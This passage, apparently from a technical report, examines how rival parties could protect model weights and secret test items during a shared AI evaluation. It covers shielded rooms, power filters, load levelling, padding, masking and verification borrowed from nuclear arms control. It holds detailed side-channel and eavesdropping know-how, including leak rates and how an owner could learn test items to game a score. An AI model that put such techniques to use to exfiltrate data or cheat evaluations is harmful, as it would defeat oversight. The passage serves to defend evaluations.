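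NAVFAC specifies 100 dB of shielding up to 10 GHz for welded rooms, but its default for bolted rooms is 60 dB. Bolted rooms would suit a shared site well because the parties could bring their own panels instead of trusting metal the host had put in the walls. Some makers say their bolted rooms also reach 100 dB, so the parties should specify that figure rather than the default.

IEEE 299, a civilian standard, describes how to measure a room's shielding but sets no pass mark. Anyone can buy it, which makes it a natural choice for rivals. But its tests normally start at 9 kHz, so the rivals would have to add tests at lower frequencies, where the shield is weakest.

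NATO grades equipment as well as rooms. Its standard SDIP-27 has three levels for equipment, according to Interelectronix's *Shielding standards*. By public accounts, Level A equipment is safe against an eavesdropper about a metre away, Level B at about 20 metres and Level C at about 100 metres. A companion procedure sorts rooms into zones by how much distance and walls weaken a signal, and the zone determines which level of equipment a room needs. SDIP-29 covers installation, including grounding and the distances between cables. AI accelerators are ordinary commercial products, so a shared site would probably have to rely on the room for protection.

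The distance between cables matters because a wire carrying secrets can pass some of its signal to a neighbouring wire. Engineers call circuits that carry unencrypted secrets red and all others black, and keep the two apart. In slides for a 2005 talk, Kuhn mentions a case from 1960 in which British intelligence found plain text on the French embassy's encrypted telex cable in London. The cipher machine worked, but the unencrypted message had also leaked onto the outgoing line. At a shared site, everything connected to the rack is red, so the black wires for the guards' cameras and alarms should run well away from it.

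### What stays secret

The limits that TEMPEST-certified equipment must meet are classified, as are the full test procedures and the reasons for those limits. Kuhn reports in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005) that freedom of information requests produced only terminology and well-known test methods. Governments also restrict exports of certified products. Even the details of an ordinary room can be sensitive. NAVFAC warns designers that naming a project's location together with its attenuation may raise the document's classification.

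Secret standards are a much bigger problem between rivals than within an alliance. A Chinese test owner could not read the standard behind an American certificate, buy the certified equipment or repeat the test. An American model owner could not explain why it insists on a particular limit without hinting at what American eavesdroppers can do. Kuhn adds that an agency that both sets limits and spies on other countries' signals has a conflict of interest.

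The parties would therefore need a limit that they can derive from published data. NSA 94-106 gives them a public target of 100 dB, and IEEE 299 gives them a public method for measuring shielding. Neither explains why 100 dB is enough for an AI rack, so the parties would have to work that out themselves.

### A link budget

A link budget adds up everything that strengthens or weakens a signal on its way to a receiver. In this example, a plain antenna 1 metre from an unshielded rack can just detect an emission, with signal and noise equal. The rack is then enclosed in a 100 dB shield. One eavesdropper has a sensor just outside the shield, still only 1 metre from the rack. Another has a van 30 metres away with six television-type antennas, which Kuhn credits with a combined gain of 16 dB.

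| | Sensor behind the shield | Van at 30 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio at 1 metre, no shield | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| Shield | −100 dB | −100 dB |
| Extra distance | 0 dB | −30 dB |
| Antenna gain | 0 dB | +16 dB |
| Result | −100 dB | −114 dB |
| Repetitions needed to get back to 0 dB | 10 billion | 250 billion |
| Time at 100 repetitions a second | 3 years | 80 years |

The eavesdropper would also have to keep the recordings aligned for all that time, compared with less than three hours for a sensor behind a 60 dB shield.

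Individual weights are much safer than these figures suggest, because they cannot be detected in a single recording at 1 metre. Horvath and colleagues used 2 million recordings at that distance and still could not reliably pick out the right value. Getting the same result through an additional 100 dB of shielding would require 10 billion times as many recordings, which would take about 6 million years.

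If a test item runs only once, an eavesdropper has no repeated signals to average, so the Shannon–Hartley formula is a better guide. For an emission that fills 1 GHz of bandwidth, a generous assumption for the eavesdropper, the formula limits leakage to about 0.14 bits per second at a signal-to-noise ratio of −100 dB and about 1,400 at −60 dB. To lose no more than ten test items in a ten-hour run, leakage must stay below about 1.4 bits per second. On these assumptions, a 100 dB room protects the test, but a 60 dB room may not.

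The margin is smaller if the hardware emits stronger signals. Researchers were able to read the memory signals of some gaming cards from 6 metres away, which makes those signals about 16 dB stronger than the example assumes. At that strength, the upper limit on the hidden sensor's data rate rises to nearly 6 bits per second. Moving the wall from 1 metre to 2 metres from the rack brings the limit back down to about 1.4 bits per second.

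Kuhn also arrives at 100 dB, but for computer screens. He concludes that a 60 dB room is adequate if the equipment inside meets the civilian interference limits for offices and the eavesdropper stays 30 metres away. Protection against an eavesdropper just outside the wall takes another 40 dB. His calculation allows for averaging only 32 screen images, because he expects an eavesdropper to have trouble with the timing. A language model reuses its weights for hours, so an eavesdropper who solved the timing problem could gain far more from averaging than Kuhn allowed. Servers also usually have to meet only the looser industrial limits. A 60 dB room with a 30-metre distance therefore leaves less safety margin for an AI rack than for office equipment.

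These budgets cover signals that the hardware gives off by itself. An attacker can also beam a radio wave at a chip and study the reflection, which changes slightly as the circuits switch. Awal and Rahman (2026) found that reflections at frequencies where the shields were less effective still revealed a processor's state when shielding suppressed the processor's own emissions. A shielded room should do better than a small shield on a circuit board, since the wave must cross the wall twice and would lose 200 dB in a room with 100 dB of shielding. The guards' sensors can also detect the beam.

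### A cheaper enclosure with added noise

In May 2026, MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposed enclosing a group of eight Nvidia racks in thin sheet metal instead of using a 100 dB room. Cables, water and air would pass through channels with at least two right-angled bends, backed up by honeycomb mesh. More metal sheets would separate the racks. A tempered glass plate under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel.

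The design makes up for the thinner protection with radio noise. A transmitter inside the enclosure aims noise at the racks that is far stronger than anything the hardware normally emits. Inspectors use an antenna behind the transmitter to check for unexpected signals. They can check during brief pauses in the noise, or subtract the noise, since they know exactly what they are sending. Ordinary radios have removed 39 dB of known noise by subtraction. To avoid detection, a hidden transmitter has to keep its signal so weak that the noise drowns it out.

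MIRI calculates that limiting leakage across a 1 GHz band to 1 kilobit per second requires a signal-to-noise ratio of −62 dB or lower. It estimates that the materials to shield eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the racks' value of about $32 million. The steel for the walls accounts for a few hundred dollars, and most of the rest is for power filters and perhaps the radio equipment. The estimate excludes guards and inspections, and dismantling a sample of ten racks could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. The estimate is also based on three weeks of desk research, and MIRI recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone relies on the design.

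The design allows a leak of a few kilobits per second because it is meant to stop hidden AI workloads. A test owner needs a leak roughly a thousand times smaller. Limiting it to 1.4 bits per second over the same 1 GHz band requires a signal-to-noise ratio of about −90 dB.

More noise would not necessarily close the gap. MIRI's formula multiplies the benefit of the shield by the benefit of the noise. That works for a receiver hidden in another rack, because the signal has to cross metal to reach it while the noise in that rack is at full strength. But the metal weakens the noise as much as the signal on the way out of the enclosure, so the formula doesn't work for a host's antenna outside. Suppose the unshielded emission would match the background noise outside. A 40 dB shield and added noise 40 dB stronger than the emission would then give a signal-to-noise ratio outside of about −43 dB,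 whereas the formula gives −80 dB. The parties could get nearly the full benefit of both by putting the noise source in a gap between two metal shells.

The parties would also have to decide who controls the noise. In MIRI's plan, the inspectors control it, and they have no interest in the owner's secrets leaking. At a shared site, a party that knew the noise could subtract it from its own recordings. Each party could instead supply its own noise source, so that neither could remove all the noise.

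MIRI needs something cheap enough to install around AI clusters all over the world, but an evaluation site may need only one room. The parties can probably afford the full 100 dB of shielding for that room and use the noise as additional protection.

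## Filtered power, steadier loads and padded workloads

The power cable into a steel room can carry signals out through the wall, so builders fit a filter where each wire crosses the shield. These filters block radio frequencies very well but hardly affect the slower rise and fall of the rack's power draw. To hide those changes, the parties have to even out the draw with batteries or dummy loads, or make the workload itself more uniform.

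### What a power filter lets through

A low-pass filter passes slow changes and blocks fast ones. The simplest kind has a coil in series with the wire and a capacitor connecting the wire to its return. The coil resists rapid changes in current, and the capacitor gives fast ripples a short way back to their source. The filter starts to work above roughly

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

where L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitance. A coil of 100 microhenries and a capacitor of 25 microfarads give about 3.2 kHz. At ten times that frequency, this filter removes about 40 dB, and makers chain several stages together to reach 100 dB.

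The passband, the range below this frequency, has to include the mains frequency of 50 or 60 Hz, or the rack would get no power. MIRI says it must extend to at least ten times the mains frequency, because a narrower passband would waste a lot of power. Lowering the limit from 3.2 kHz to 320 Hz could take a coil and a capacitor each ten times larger. On a 230-volt, 50 Hz line carrying 100 amperes, the larger capacitor would draw about 18 amperes and the larger coil would drop about 31 volts.

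Filters sold for secure rooms differ most at low frequencies. One model listed by DirectIndustry, an online catalogue, has a passband that ends at 3 or 5 kHz and removes more than 100 dB from 14 kHz upwards. Radius Power's *RPT5510 Series* removes 10 dB at 14 kHz, 40 dB at 100 kHz and 70 dB from 1 MHz. Holland Shielding's *Pluggable TEMPEST filter 8070 TDS* is rated at 60 dB, and only from 100 kHz. A buyer therefore can't tell from the TEMPEST label alone how well a filter works below 100 kHz. Larger capacitors to earth would improve filtering at low frequencies, but Radius Power notes that they also leak more current to earth, which safety rules limit.

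Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the AI workload signal on an H200's own cable was below about 20 kHz. Even the DirectIndustry filter would barely weaken the part below 3 or 5 kHz. The server's power supply weakens changes faster than about 20 Hz before they reach the wall, but the slower changes that remain are well inside the filter's passband.

A filter is still worth having, because one that attenuates signals by 100 dB from 14 kHz upwards would stop any voltage-regulator noise that reaches the mains. But no filter of this kind can hide a rise in a rack's power draw from 20 to 40 kilowatts, because the cable has to deliver the extra power.

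### How much the passband could carry

MIRI calculates the channel capacity of a 10 kHz passband. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives

10,000 × log₂(1 + 1) = 10,000 bits per second

and if the signal is 100 times as strong, it gives

10,000 × log₂(1 + 100) ≈ 67,000 bits per second.

At the lower single-cable rate, sending a thousand test items would take about eight and a half minutes, and sending seventy billion 8-bit weights would take 1.8 years. At the higher rate, these would take 77 seconds and 97 days. MIRI's group of eight racks has 64 cables, for a total of 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second.

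These are upper limits for a deliberate transmitter with perfect coding. MIRI notes that real devices never quite reach them, and the software-only demonstration it cites reached about 1 kilobit per second. Passive leakage is far slower. Fu and colleagues got half a bit in 320 seconds from an A100's power readings, a rate about six million times lower than 10 kilobits per second. Other attacks might do better, but the 10-kilobit figure is not an estimate of how much a host would learn by listening.

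MIRI proposes adding noise to the cable to limit deliberate signalling, and expects this to reduce the capacity to tens of bits per second. Limiting a 10 kHz band to 30 bits per second requires noise about 480 times as powerful as the signal. That is feasible against a faint signal of a few kilohertz, but to hide a one-kilowatt swing in the load the same way, the parties would need random swings of about 22 kilowatts.

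### Batteries and spinning shafts

A double-conversion backup supply turns the mains current into direct current and then back into alternating current, which keeps many fast changes in the rack's power use from reaching the mains. Slow changes still reach the mains because the battery is normally idle and the supply draws as much power as the rack uses.

A motor-generator uses the host's electricity to turn a motor, which drives a generator inside the guarded zone. If the shaft has an insulating section, no conductor connects the two sides. The spinning mass also smooths short changes in load. In a machine that stores 5 megajoules, a 10-kilowatt change lasting one second alters the stored energy by 0.2%. The same change lasting ten minutes takes 6 megajoules, more than the machine holds, so the motor has to draw the difference from the host.

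Batteries can cover longer changes. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that uses coils and capacitors for brief swings and a battery for slower ones. Its controller follows the rule

di_B/dt + β i_B + di_R/dt = 0

where i_R is the rack's current, i_B is the current that goes into the battery, and β sets how fast the grid's share may change. The grid supplies the sum of the two currents, which therefore moves towards the rack's current by a fraction β of the remaining gap each second. If β is 0.1, a regular 10-kilowatt swing in the rack shrinks as follows:

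| Length of one cycle | Swing left on the host's side |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.16 kW |
| 10 seconds | 1.6 kW |
| 1 minute | 6.9 kW |
| 10 minutes | almost 10 kW |

This suits the electricity grid, which copes well with gradual changes. But at a shared site, a host could still see that one part of the test was harder than another, and might pick out answers that take ten seconds each.

A site with a single rack could unplug it from the mains and run it on a battery. A rack and pumps drawing 40 kilowatts would use 400 kilowatt-hours in ten hours, well within the capacity of a container-sized battery. The guards would charge the battery beforehand, disconnect the host's cable for the whole test, and reconnect it afterwards. The host would learn only how much energy the battery needed to recharge, and the parties could hide that too by first draining it to an agreed level. A battery that size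 is a fire risk, so it would need its own compartment, which should still be behind the guards. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a battery that levels a load has to charge and discharge in time with the work, so a meter on the battery would reveal the rhythm that no longer shows on the mains cable.

### Dummy loads

The parties could also keep the load constant by adding a bank of resistors that brings the total draw up to 40 kilowatts at all times. If the rack averages 30 kilowatts over ten hours, the resistors use 100 kilowatt-hours, worth perhaps $20. Unlike a battery, resistors on the same cooling loop also keep the heat nearly constant, so the fans and the outgoing water reveal much less.

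*ARMOR-IMC* (2026) tests the idea on a much smaller scale, with a chip that recognises handwritten digits. The chip drew different average power for each digit, so the researchers added a current sink that raised the average to the same level for all ten. This did not necessarily equalise the shape of the signal within a run. They also tried adding a random load, redrawn for every run. The random load should work well for a test item that runs once, but an eavesdropper can average it away over many repeats.

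A resistor bank that reacts late leaves a short spike each time the rack's load changes, so it works best with a small battery or capacitor bank between it and the host. The resistor bank is also an excellent transmitter, because anyone who controls it can vary the site's power by many kilowatts. Both sides should therefore inspect its controller, which should be too simple to hide a program in.

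### Smoothing built for the grid

Recent accelerators already have some load levelling, because large training runs were straining the grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) describes work by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia on three remedies. The first is software that runs extra matrix multiplications whenever a chip's activity drops. It could hold power at up to 100% of the chip's rating and slowed the real work by less than 5%. The second, built into Nvidia's GB200, sets a minimum power level for each chip and limits how fast its power draw can rise or fall. The third is energy storage in the rack.

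The GB200 feature cannot hold power draw constant. Its minimum can be set no higher than 90% of the chip's rated power, and short peaks may reach 110%, which leaves a range of at least 20% of rated power. For 72 chips rated at about 1,000 watts each, that is about 14 kilowatts. In a simulation with the 90% setting, the feature increased energy use by 10.5%.

Nvidia's later GB300 racks add capacitors. The company's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports that they store 65 joules per chip and that, during training, they cut peak draw by 30% and "largely eliminated" the variations at the rack's input. But 65 joules can offset a 1,000-watt dip for only 65 milliseconds. A chip that draws 500 watts more than usual during a ten-second answer uses an extra 5,000 joules, about 77 times what the capacitors store per chip.

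*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that an always-on software smoother, drawing up to 800 watts, completely removed the training pulses across a region-scale cluster. That is a strong result for the grid, but the power curve of a 100-megawatt site can look flat while individual racks still vary by kilowatts.

Smoothing made for the grid is therefore not enough for secrecy. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as a typical range that utilities worry about, and a utility might accept swings of 10 megawatts on a 100-megawatt job. Changes slower than 0.1 Hz are harmless to generators if gradual enough, but they reach a host's meter with the least loss. A small remaining ripple is also harmless to a turbine, but an eavesdropper can detect it by averaging over thousands of cycles.

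The built-in features can still help if the parties use them differently. They could set the minimum power draw to the highest level the feature allows, bring the chips up to that level before the first test item, and hold them there until an agreed time after the last one. The meter would then show a single block of power use of fixed length, with some ripple. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* warns that Nvidia's hardware feature wears out after one to two years of use, but a one-day test would add little wear.

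### Making every item look alike

Load levelling hides the computation from anyone measuring power draw in the plant room. Signals measured closer to the chips still vary with the computation, so the parties also need to make different test items produce similar signals.

In two studies, irregular timing did little to disguise training as inference. Kimpson varied the timing of training steps or lowered the card's power limit, and software that knew only the declared work still flagged at least 99.9% of five-second segments. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, adding enough random idle time to make training take 159% longer hid only 24% of five-minute recordings. However, making training look like inference is harder than making one question look like another.

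The most direct method is padding. The software adds blank tokens to every question to match the length of the longest one. It also keeps the model generating text to a fixed length after the real answer ends, then discards the extra text. Much inference software skips blank tokens to save time, so the parties would have to turn that shortcut off.

An evaluation might have 1,000 items whose answers average 1,000 tokens and never exceed 4,000, on a model that writes each answer at 100 tokens a second. Rounding each answer up to 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens is a compromise that needs less padding than extending every answer to 4,000. Suppose 400, 300, 200 and 100 items fall into those groups, respectively.

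| Padding | Tokens written | Time, one item at a time | Time, 32 at once | What an observer learns from each answer's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 million | 2.8 hours | 5 minutes | Up to 12 bits |
| Four lengths | 1.3 million | 3.6 hours | 7 minutes | About 1.8 bits |
| One length | 4.0 million | 11.1 hours | 21 minutes | Nothing |

Full padding quadruples the writing time, so the evaluation takes 21 minutes instead of five. That is acceptable for an evaluation but would hardly be practical for a commercial service. Padding the questions adds little time, since the chip reads a prompt much faster than it writes an answer. Cutting off answers longer than 4,000 tokens could change the score, so the parties could choose the limit by first running similar public questions.

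Batches need a constant size too, or the load will depend on when each answer ends. In a fixed batch, 32 items start and stop together. A thousand items fill 31 batches with eight left over, so the last batch needs 24 decoys.

Items should also run in random order, so that an eavesdropper can't match a series of clues against a list of suspected questions. A program that both sides have inspected should generate the order inside the room and delete it after scoring.

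### Decoy items

The parties could mix in many more decoys. If 3,000 invented questions accompany 1,000 real ones, an eavesdropper who recovers 100 questions gets only about 25 real ones. But a dishonest model owner can train on all 100 without knowing which are real. Decoys that cover other subjects are more useful for hiding what the test is about.

*Beyond Wireless Security* (2026) proposes a simpler decoy: multiplying random matrices of the same sizes as the model's. In its demonstration, this extra work raised the machine's activity enough to mask the peak from each real request, at least from an eavesdropper with coarse measurements. An eavesdropper with a closer probe might still tell random numbers from real ones, so ordinary questions run through the real model make better decoys.

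### Limits on repetition

Each item should run only once. If the machine crashes, the parties should replace the interrupted items with reserves instead of rerunning them. Some evaluations need several answers to the same question because a model's answers vary. For these, the software can read the question once, store the result, and write all the answers from it, so the prefill signal occurs only once. Each answer still gives a recording that depends on the question.

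Limits on the total number of runs protect the weights, but padding puts the parties' interests in conflict. Full padding hides the answer lengths but makes the model write 4 million tokens. Processing one item at a time takes 4 million passes through the weights, twice the number of recordings that Horvath and colleagues used at one metre. Batches of 32 reduce this to 128,000 passes. An attacker who averages one recording per pass then loses about 15 dB of signal-to-noise ratio, although having 32 inputs in each pass may offset some of that loss.

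The parties could therefore agree on a cap of, say, 150,000 passes and have the inspected software stop there. The discarded text should never leave the room, because it would give the test owner about 3 million more known inputs.

### Masking and shuffling the arithmetic

Masking splits a secret number into random parts. Suppose a weight is 5 and the chip counts in whole numbers from 0 to 255, then starts again at 0. The software picks a random number, say 200, and stores the weight as 61 and 200, which add up to 5 in this arithmetic. To multiply the weight by 3, the chip multiplies each part separately and gets 183 and 88, which add up to 15. The random number changes on every run, so neither part alone is related to the weight.

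An attacker can still combine the leakage from both parts, but in noisy conditions the number of recordings needed grows roughly with the square of the number for an unmasked weight, so 300,000 could become tens of billions. The chip has to fetch two numbers for every weight, which would roughly halve decode speed, and constantly generate new random numbers. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a masked accelerator for simple networks that use fixed-point numbers. Large language models mostly use floating-point numbers, for which this kind of splitting doesn't work cleanly. Masking the weights also leaves the test items exposed unless the software splits the inputs in the same way.

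Shuffling is easier to add. If the chip works through 64 blocks of a matrix in random order, an attacker who adds up the signal over all 64 possible moments needs about 64 times as many recordings as without shuffling. An attacker who looks at one fixed moment needs about 4,096 times as many. Changing the order of additions can slightly alter floating-point results, so the same question might occasionally get a different answer. The parties can avoid this by shuffling only blocks whose results the chip doesn't add together.

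Mohammadi and colleagues also describe balanced logic, in which a fixed number of bits switch in every operation. This would deal with the leak at its source, but it requires a different chip.

No one has published a test of any of these methods on a data-centre accelerator running a large language model. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, which describes recovering words from a small computer, leaves low-overhead defences to future work.

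### Hiding the choice of experts

Padding to equal lengths does not hide which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. Obscuring those choices is only a partial defence, since Nuriyev and Kulp found that random errors in an eavesdropper's view of them reduced text recovery but did not prevent it.

They suggest adding random noise to the router, but that would change the model under test. They also suggest making every expert do the same amount of work. If a model picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, running all of them would take 32 times as much expert computation. Batching greatly reduces this overhead. With 256 answers at once, each expert receives eight tokens on average, so the software could pad every expert's share to 24 tokens for about three times the work. It would need more padding if the router sends far more tokens to some experts than to others.

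Nuriyev and Kulp also suggest relabelling the experts from time to time, which adds almost no overhead. At a shared site, a program inside the room could randomly reassign the experts to different chips before each batch. A model owner that had practised on its own machines would then not know which chip held which expert. The program would have to keep the assignment secret even from the model's owner. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure the overhead or effectiveness of any of these defences.

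## How each side can check a room it did not build

Both parties can read the code that pads and shuffles the work, but steel, filters and batteries are harder to check, especially for a party that did not supply them. The test owner may suspect that the host left a seam unwelded or hid a recorder in a ceiling panel. The host may suspect a visiting engineer of swapping a power filter for a weaker one. A party that doesn't want to be tested could also exaggerate a leak to stop the evaluation. Neither side can rely on a certificate from the other's security agency, so each needs checks it can carry out itself.

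### The warhead precedent

Arms-control inspectors faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Radiation measurements can confirm that a sealed container holds weapons plutonium, but they can also reveal how the weapon is designed. Shea (2001) writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that inspectors must have no chance of learning design secrets but must still be confident that the result is credible and independent. The solution was an information barrier, which uses equipment and procedures to compare the measurements with agreed thresholds and show the inspector only a pass or a fail.

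Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, separates the checks into certification and authentication. In certification, the owner of the secret makes sure the equipment doesn't reveal it. The owner tests for sound, radio emissions and high-frequency signals on cables, and also checks for indirect clues, such as a short measuring time, which would indicate a stronger radiation source. In authentication, the inspector makes sure the equipment works as specified and nobody has altered it.

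In a warhead inspection, only the host has a secret to protect, but at a shared AI site both the model owner and the test owner do. Each therefore has to certify the room and authenticate the equipment. Tolk would let only trusted staff be alone with the equipment after certification. Since no one at a shared site has the trust of both parties, no one should be alone with it.

The Trilateral Initiative (1996 to 2002) brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes its design, including an information barrier. The barrier had to block electromagnetic signals in both directions, with other measures against infrared and sound if necessary. Incoming signals matter because a host could otherwise use radio to make altered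 equipment show a pass. The paper doesn't give an attenuation figure.

A related American specification, for a system at Russia's Mayak storage site, is more concrete. *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) lets the two sides decide the level of shielding jointly. It recommends a cabinet rated at 30 dB at 1 GHz and a power filter that removes more than 100 dB from 14 kHz to 10 GHz. It also calls for measuring the whole system after assembly, even if every part has passed its own tests. The parties may then set an exclusion area around the system to keep radio emissions within limits.

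The 30 dB cabinet is a poor guide for an AI site, where the people outside the exclusion area may work for a rival. At Mayak the secrets belonged to the host, whose own staff controlled the surrounding building.

The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, offers more guidance on joint design than on leakage. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a light, battery-powered information barrier that the two countries designed together from ordinary electronic components and tested on plutonium in Scotland in 2012. The paper does not discuss emissions or shielding. Battery power removes the mains cable as a route for leaks, but the paper presents the design as a way to make the device easy to carry and use in the field.

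Information barriers have worked in demonstrations. In August 2000, American scientists measured a real nuclear weapon component in front of a Russian delegation without revealing classified information, according to MacArthur and colleagues. But Norway and the United Kingdom still call their barrier a research tool, and it is far simpler than a rack of AI accelerators.

### Accepting the room

To avoid a repeat of the Moscow embassy, the parties should start checking while the walls are still open. They also need drawings that show every pipe, cable and hollow space within a few metres of the shield. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, the hosts withheld the building plans for security reasons. The Norwegian inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the facility and doubts about whether the hosts could fake a measurement.

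Once the shield is up, the parties can measure its attenuation. A tester places a transmitter and a receiver a fixed distance apart in the open, notes the reading, and repeats the measurement with the wall between them. At 1 GHz, a 10-watt transmitter delivers about 6 milliwatts to a simple antenna a metre away. A 100 dB wall reduces this to 0.6 trillionths of a watt. That is still about 16,000 times the noise in an ordinary receiver tuned to a band 1 kHz wide, so the parties can test a 100 dB wall at this frequency without secret equipment.

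The shielding test is reliable only if the equipment is trustworthy, because a transmitter rigged to lower its power behind the wall makes the shield look better than it is. Each party should run the full test with its own transmitter and receiver, then repeat it with the other side's receiver. If one transmitter gives odd results with both receivers, the parties know to examine that transmitter. They should also test below 9 kHz, where the civilian standard normally stops, and with the water, fans and power running. They must remove every test transmitter from the room before bringing in anything secret.

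The parties don't have to reveal how sensitive their receivers are, because each can analyse its readings in private and announce only a pass or a fail. MIRI sees some deterrent value in this secrecy. An inspector can state a minimum sensitivity without revealing the real figure, so a cheat has to allow for a more sensitive receiver.

An attenuation test can't find a recorder hidden in a panel. For that, the parties can examine a random sample of parts. If a fraction p of the parts is bad, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is

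P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of a large stock of parts is bad, checking 20 at random will find at least one bad part 88% of the time. But an eavesdropper may need only one bad part. If one panel in a stock of 60 is bad, checking 20 will find it only a third of the time.

For a critical part such as a power filter, duplicates work better. The supplier delivers 11 identical filters, and the other party picks one at random to install and has a laboratory take the remaining ten apart. A supplier who has tampered with one filter has a 9% chance of having it installed and a 91% chance of being caught, assuming the laboratory can recognise the tampering. Tolk also recommends "blind buys", in which the parties buy parts anonymously so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter.

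Sampling has to happen before the test. Tolk rules out taking equipment away for inspection once it has measured a sensitive item, because the equipment may then contain secrets. Similarly, a used ceiling panel might contain a recording of the test, so neither party can safely let the other take it home. They would have to examine it together on site or destroy it.

Seals show whether anyone has opened a part since the last check. MacArthur and colleagues ask for space for several seals on every part that opens, so that each side can attach its own. If the parties lose track of a component, they must authenticate it again. MIRI suggests casting a filter's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles and recording the exact pattern at inspection. Changes in the pattern reveal later tampering, but the pattern can't reveal a fault that was already there. Replacement parts should come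 from a stock that both sides have already checked and sealed, and the parties should repeat the attenuation test after any repair to the shield.

### A rehearsal with nothing secret

Before bringing in the real model, the parties can run a public model on public questions while both sides check for leaks outside the shield. Similarly, the UK government reports that the UK–Norway team used cobalt-60 in place of weapons material to avoid spreading nuclear secrets.

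Unlike a real eavesdropper, listeners at a rehearsal know every weight and input and can repeat a question as often as they like. Ten repeats a second for 28 hours give a million recordings, and averaging them improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 60 dB. The listeners can then compare recordings of one fixed question with recordings of random ones, as Horvath and colleagues did with a gaming card. A consistent difference means that some information is leaking. The rack should also switch between heavy work and idling at a known rate, to imitate malicious software. If the listeners still detect nothing, they can set an upper limit on the leak but can't prove that it is zero.

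The public model may load the chips differently from the secret one. Langner and colleagues had the same difficulty with plutonium, because the unclassified samples inspectors could use did not truly represent the classified ones. They proposed an electronic simulator that imitates a detector's signals, so inspectors could test the system without relying on the host's samples. At an AI site, the test owner could write its own programs to put different loads on the rack.

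A rehearsal also gives the model owner labelled recordings from the actual room, which it could use to train software to read the test items. Recordings that contain only noise are useless for this, but if they contain a signal, the parties have to repair the shield and rehearse again.

Tolk warns that performance tests cannot detect a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment behave correctly during testing and differently afterwards. A seam could in principle contain electronics that close it for the test and open it later. MacArthur and colleagues address this in their own system by giving the computers no indication of whether the item being measured is secret. The parties at an AI site could mix the real run with several rehearsals, in an order drawn by lot, so that the host would not know when to open the seam. This would not work against the model owner's software, which might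 be able to distinguish public questions from unfamiliar ones.

### Monitors that can become bugs

A rehearsal tests the shield on one day. To check that it still works during the evaluation, the parties need to leave receivers running, but a receiver that can detect a leak may also be able to record it.

In a room with 100 dB of shielding, a monitor inside receives a signal 100 dB stronger than one just outside the wall. At a shared site, an antenna inside the enclosure, as in MIRI's design, would be in the best position in the building to eavesdrop, so neither party could let the other control it.

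Outside monitors pick up only what has already escaped, which may be too faint for them to notice. The parties could make a shielding failure easier to detect by putting a simple oscillator inside the shield that emits a steady tone much stronger than the rack's emissions. A receiver outside would respond if the tone grew stronger there. The receiver could be limited to a band a few hertz wide, too narrow to record much else. The parties would need several tones, because a flaw in the shield may leak at some frequencies and not at others. They would also have to keep the oscillator away from the chips, because Awal and Rahman showed that reflected radio waves can reveal a processor's state. The space between two metal shells would be a good place for it.

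The receiver also needs a safe way to report. An alarm that shows yes or no every minute for ten hours can carry up to 600 bits if malicious software in the rack trips it on purpose. That is enough for a 200-bit description of the model's architecture. If the alarm stays on once it has tripped, there are only 601 possible outcomes, so it can carry about 9 bits. If it reports only at the end, it carries one bit, but a leak can continue for hours. The alarm that stays on seems the better compromise.

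In MacArthur and colleagues' demonstration system, the circuits that passed on the measurement results let each output change only once per measurement. A separate "security watchdog", built from relays with no software, cuts the power if someone opens a door or tampers with the equipment, but doesn't show what triggered it. Cutting the power also erases the measurements, because the computers keep no secret data once they are off.

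Such secrecy makes faults hard to fix. Langner and colleagues report that their prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and took a long time to track down. They suggest showing error codes privately to the host. At an AI site, a private display for one party could expose the other's secrets, so both should see the same code from a short list. With eight possible codes, each code shown would reveal at most 3 bits.

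The parties could also record the monitors' signals in case of a later dispute:

| Remedy | Advantage | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors outside the shield only | They receive far less than sensors inside | They may record a leak as well as detect it |
| Yes-or-no alarm | It reveals very few bits | The parties can't tell a leak from a fault |
| Jointly held recordings | Both sides can investigate later | A secret copy would give one side the leaked signal |
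| Destruction after the test | Nobody can analyse the recordings later | The evidence of a breach disappears too |

Two-key encryption would prevent either party from opening a joint recording alone, but only if the recording device kept no other copy. Recording only the strength of the test tones, once a second, would be safer. That would show when a door seal failed and reveal very little about the computation. The parties could keep this record until both had accepted the score, then destroy the record and the monitors.

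### The host's room or the parties' own enclosure

All these checks are easier if the parties bring the shield with them. In a room the host built, one side of the metal may be behind concrete, and inspectors can't take the walls apart without ruining them. MIRI notes that standard, portable parts are easier to compare with their design than a building is. If the enclosure is made of bolted panels and stands on legs in an ordinary hall, guards can walk around it and look underneath, and any sensor the host has hidden in the hall's walls is outside the shield.

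The panels should be plain sheet steel, because many commercial ones have a board core between two metal skins, which leaves space for a recorder. X-rays can show whether anything is inside, and steel is cheap enough for the parties to order plenty of spares and cut some up.

Whoever supplies the panels could still leave a deliberate gap in the shielding, so each party could bring its own enclosure and put one inside the other. A gap in one would then lead only to the other side's shield. The inner enclosure is more sensitive because a recorder in its panels would be in the same space as the rack, so the party that did not supply it should choose its panels at random from a large stock. Neither side should take those panels home afterwards.

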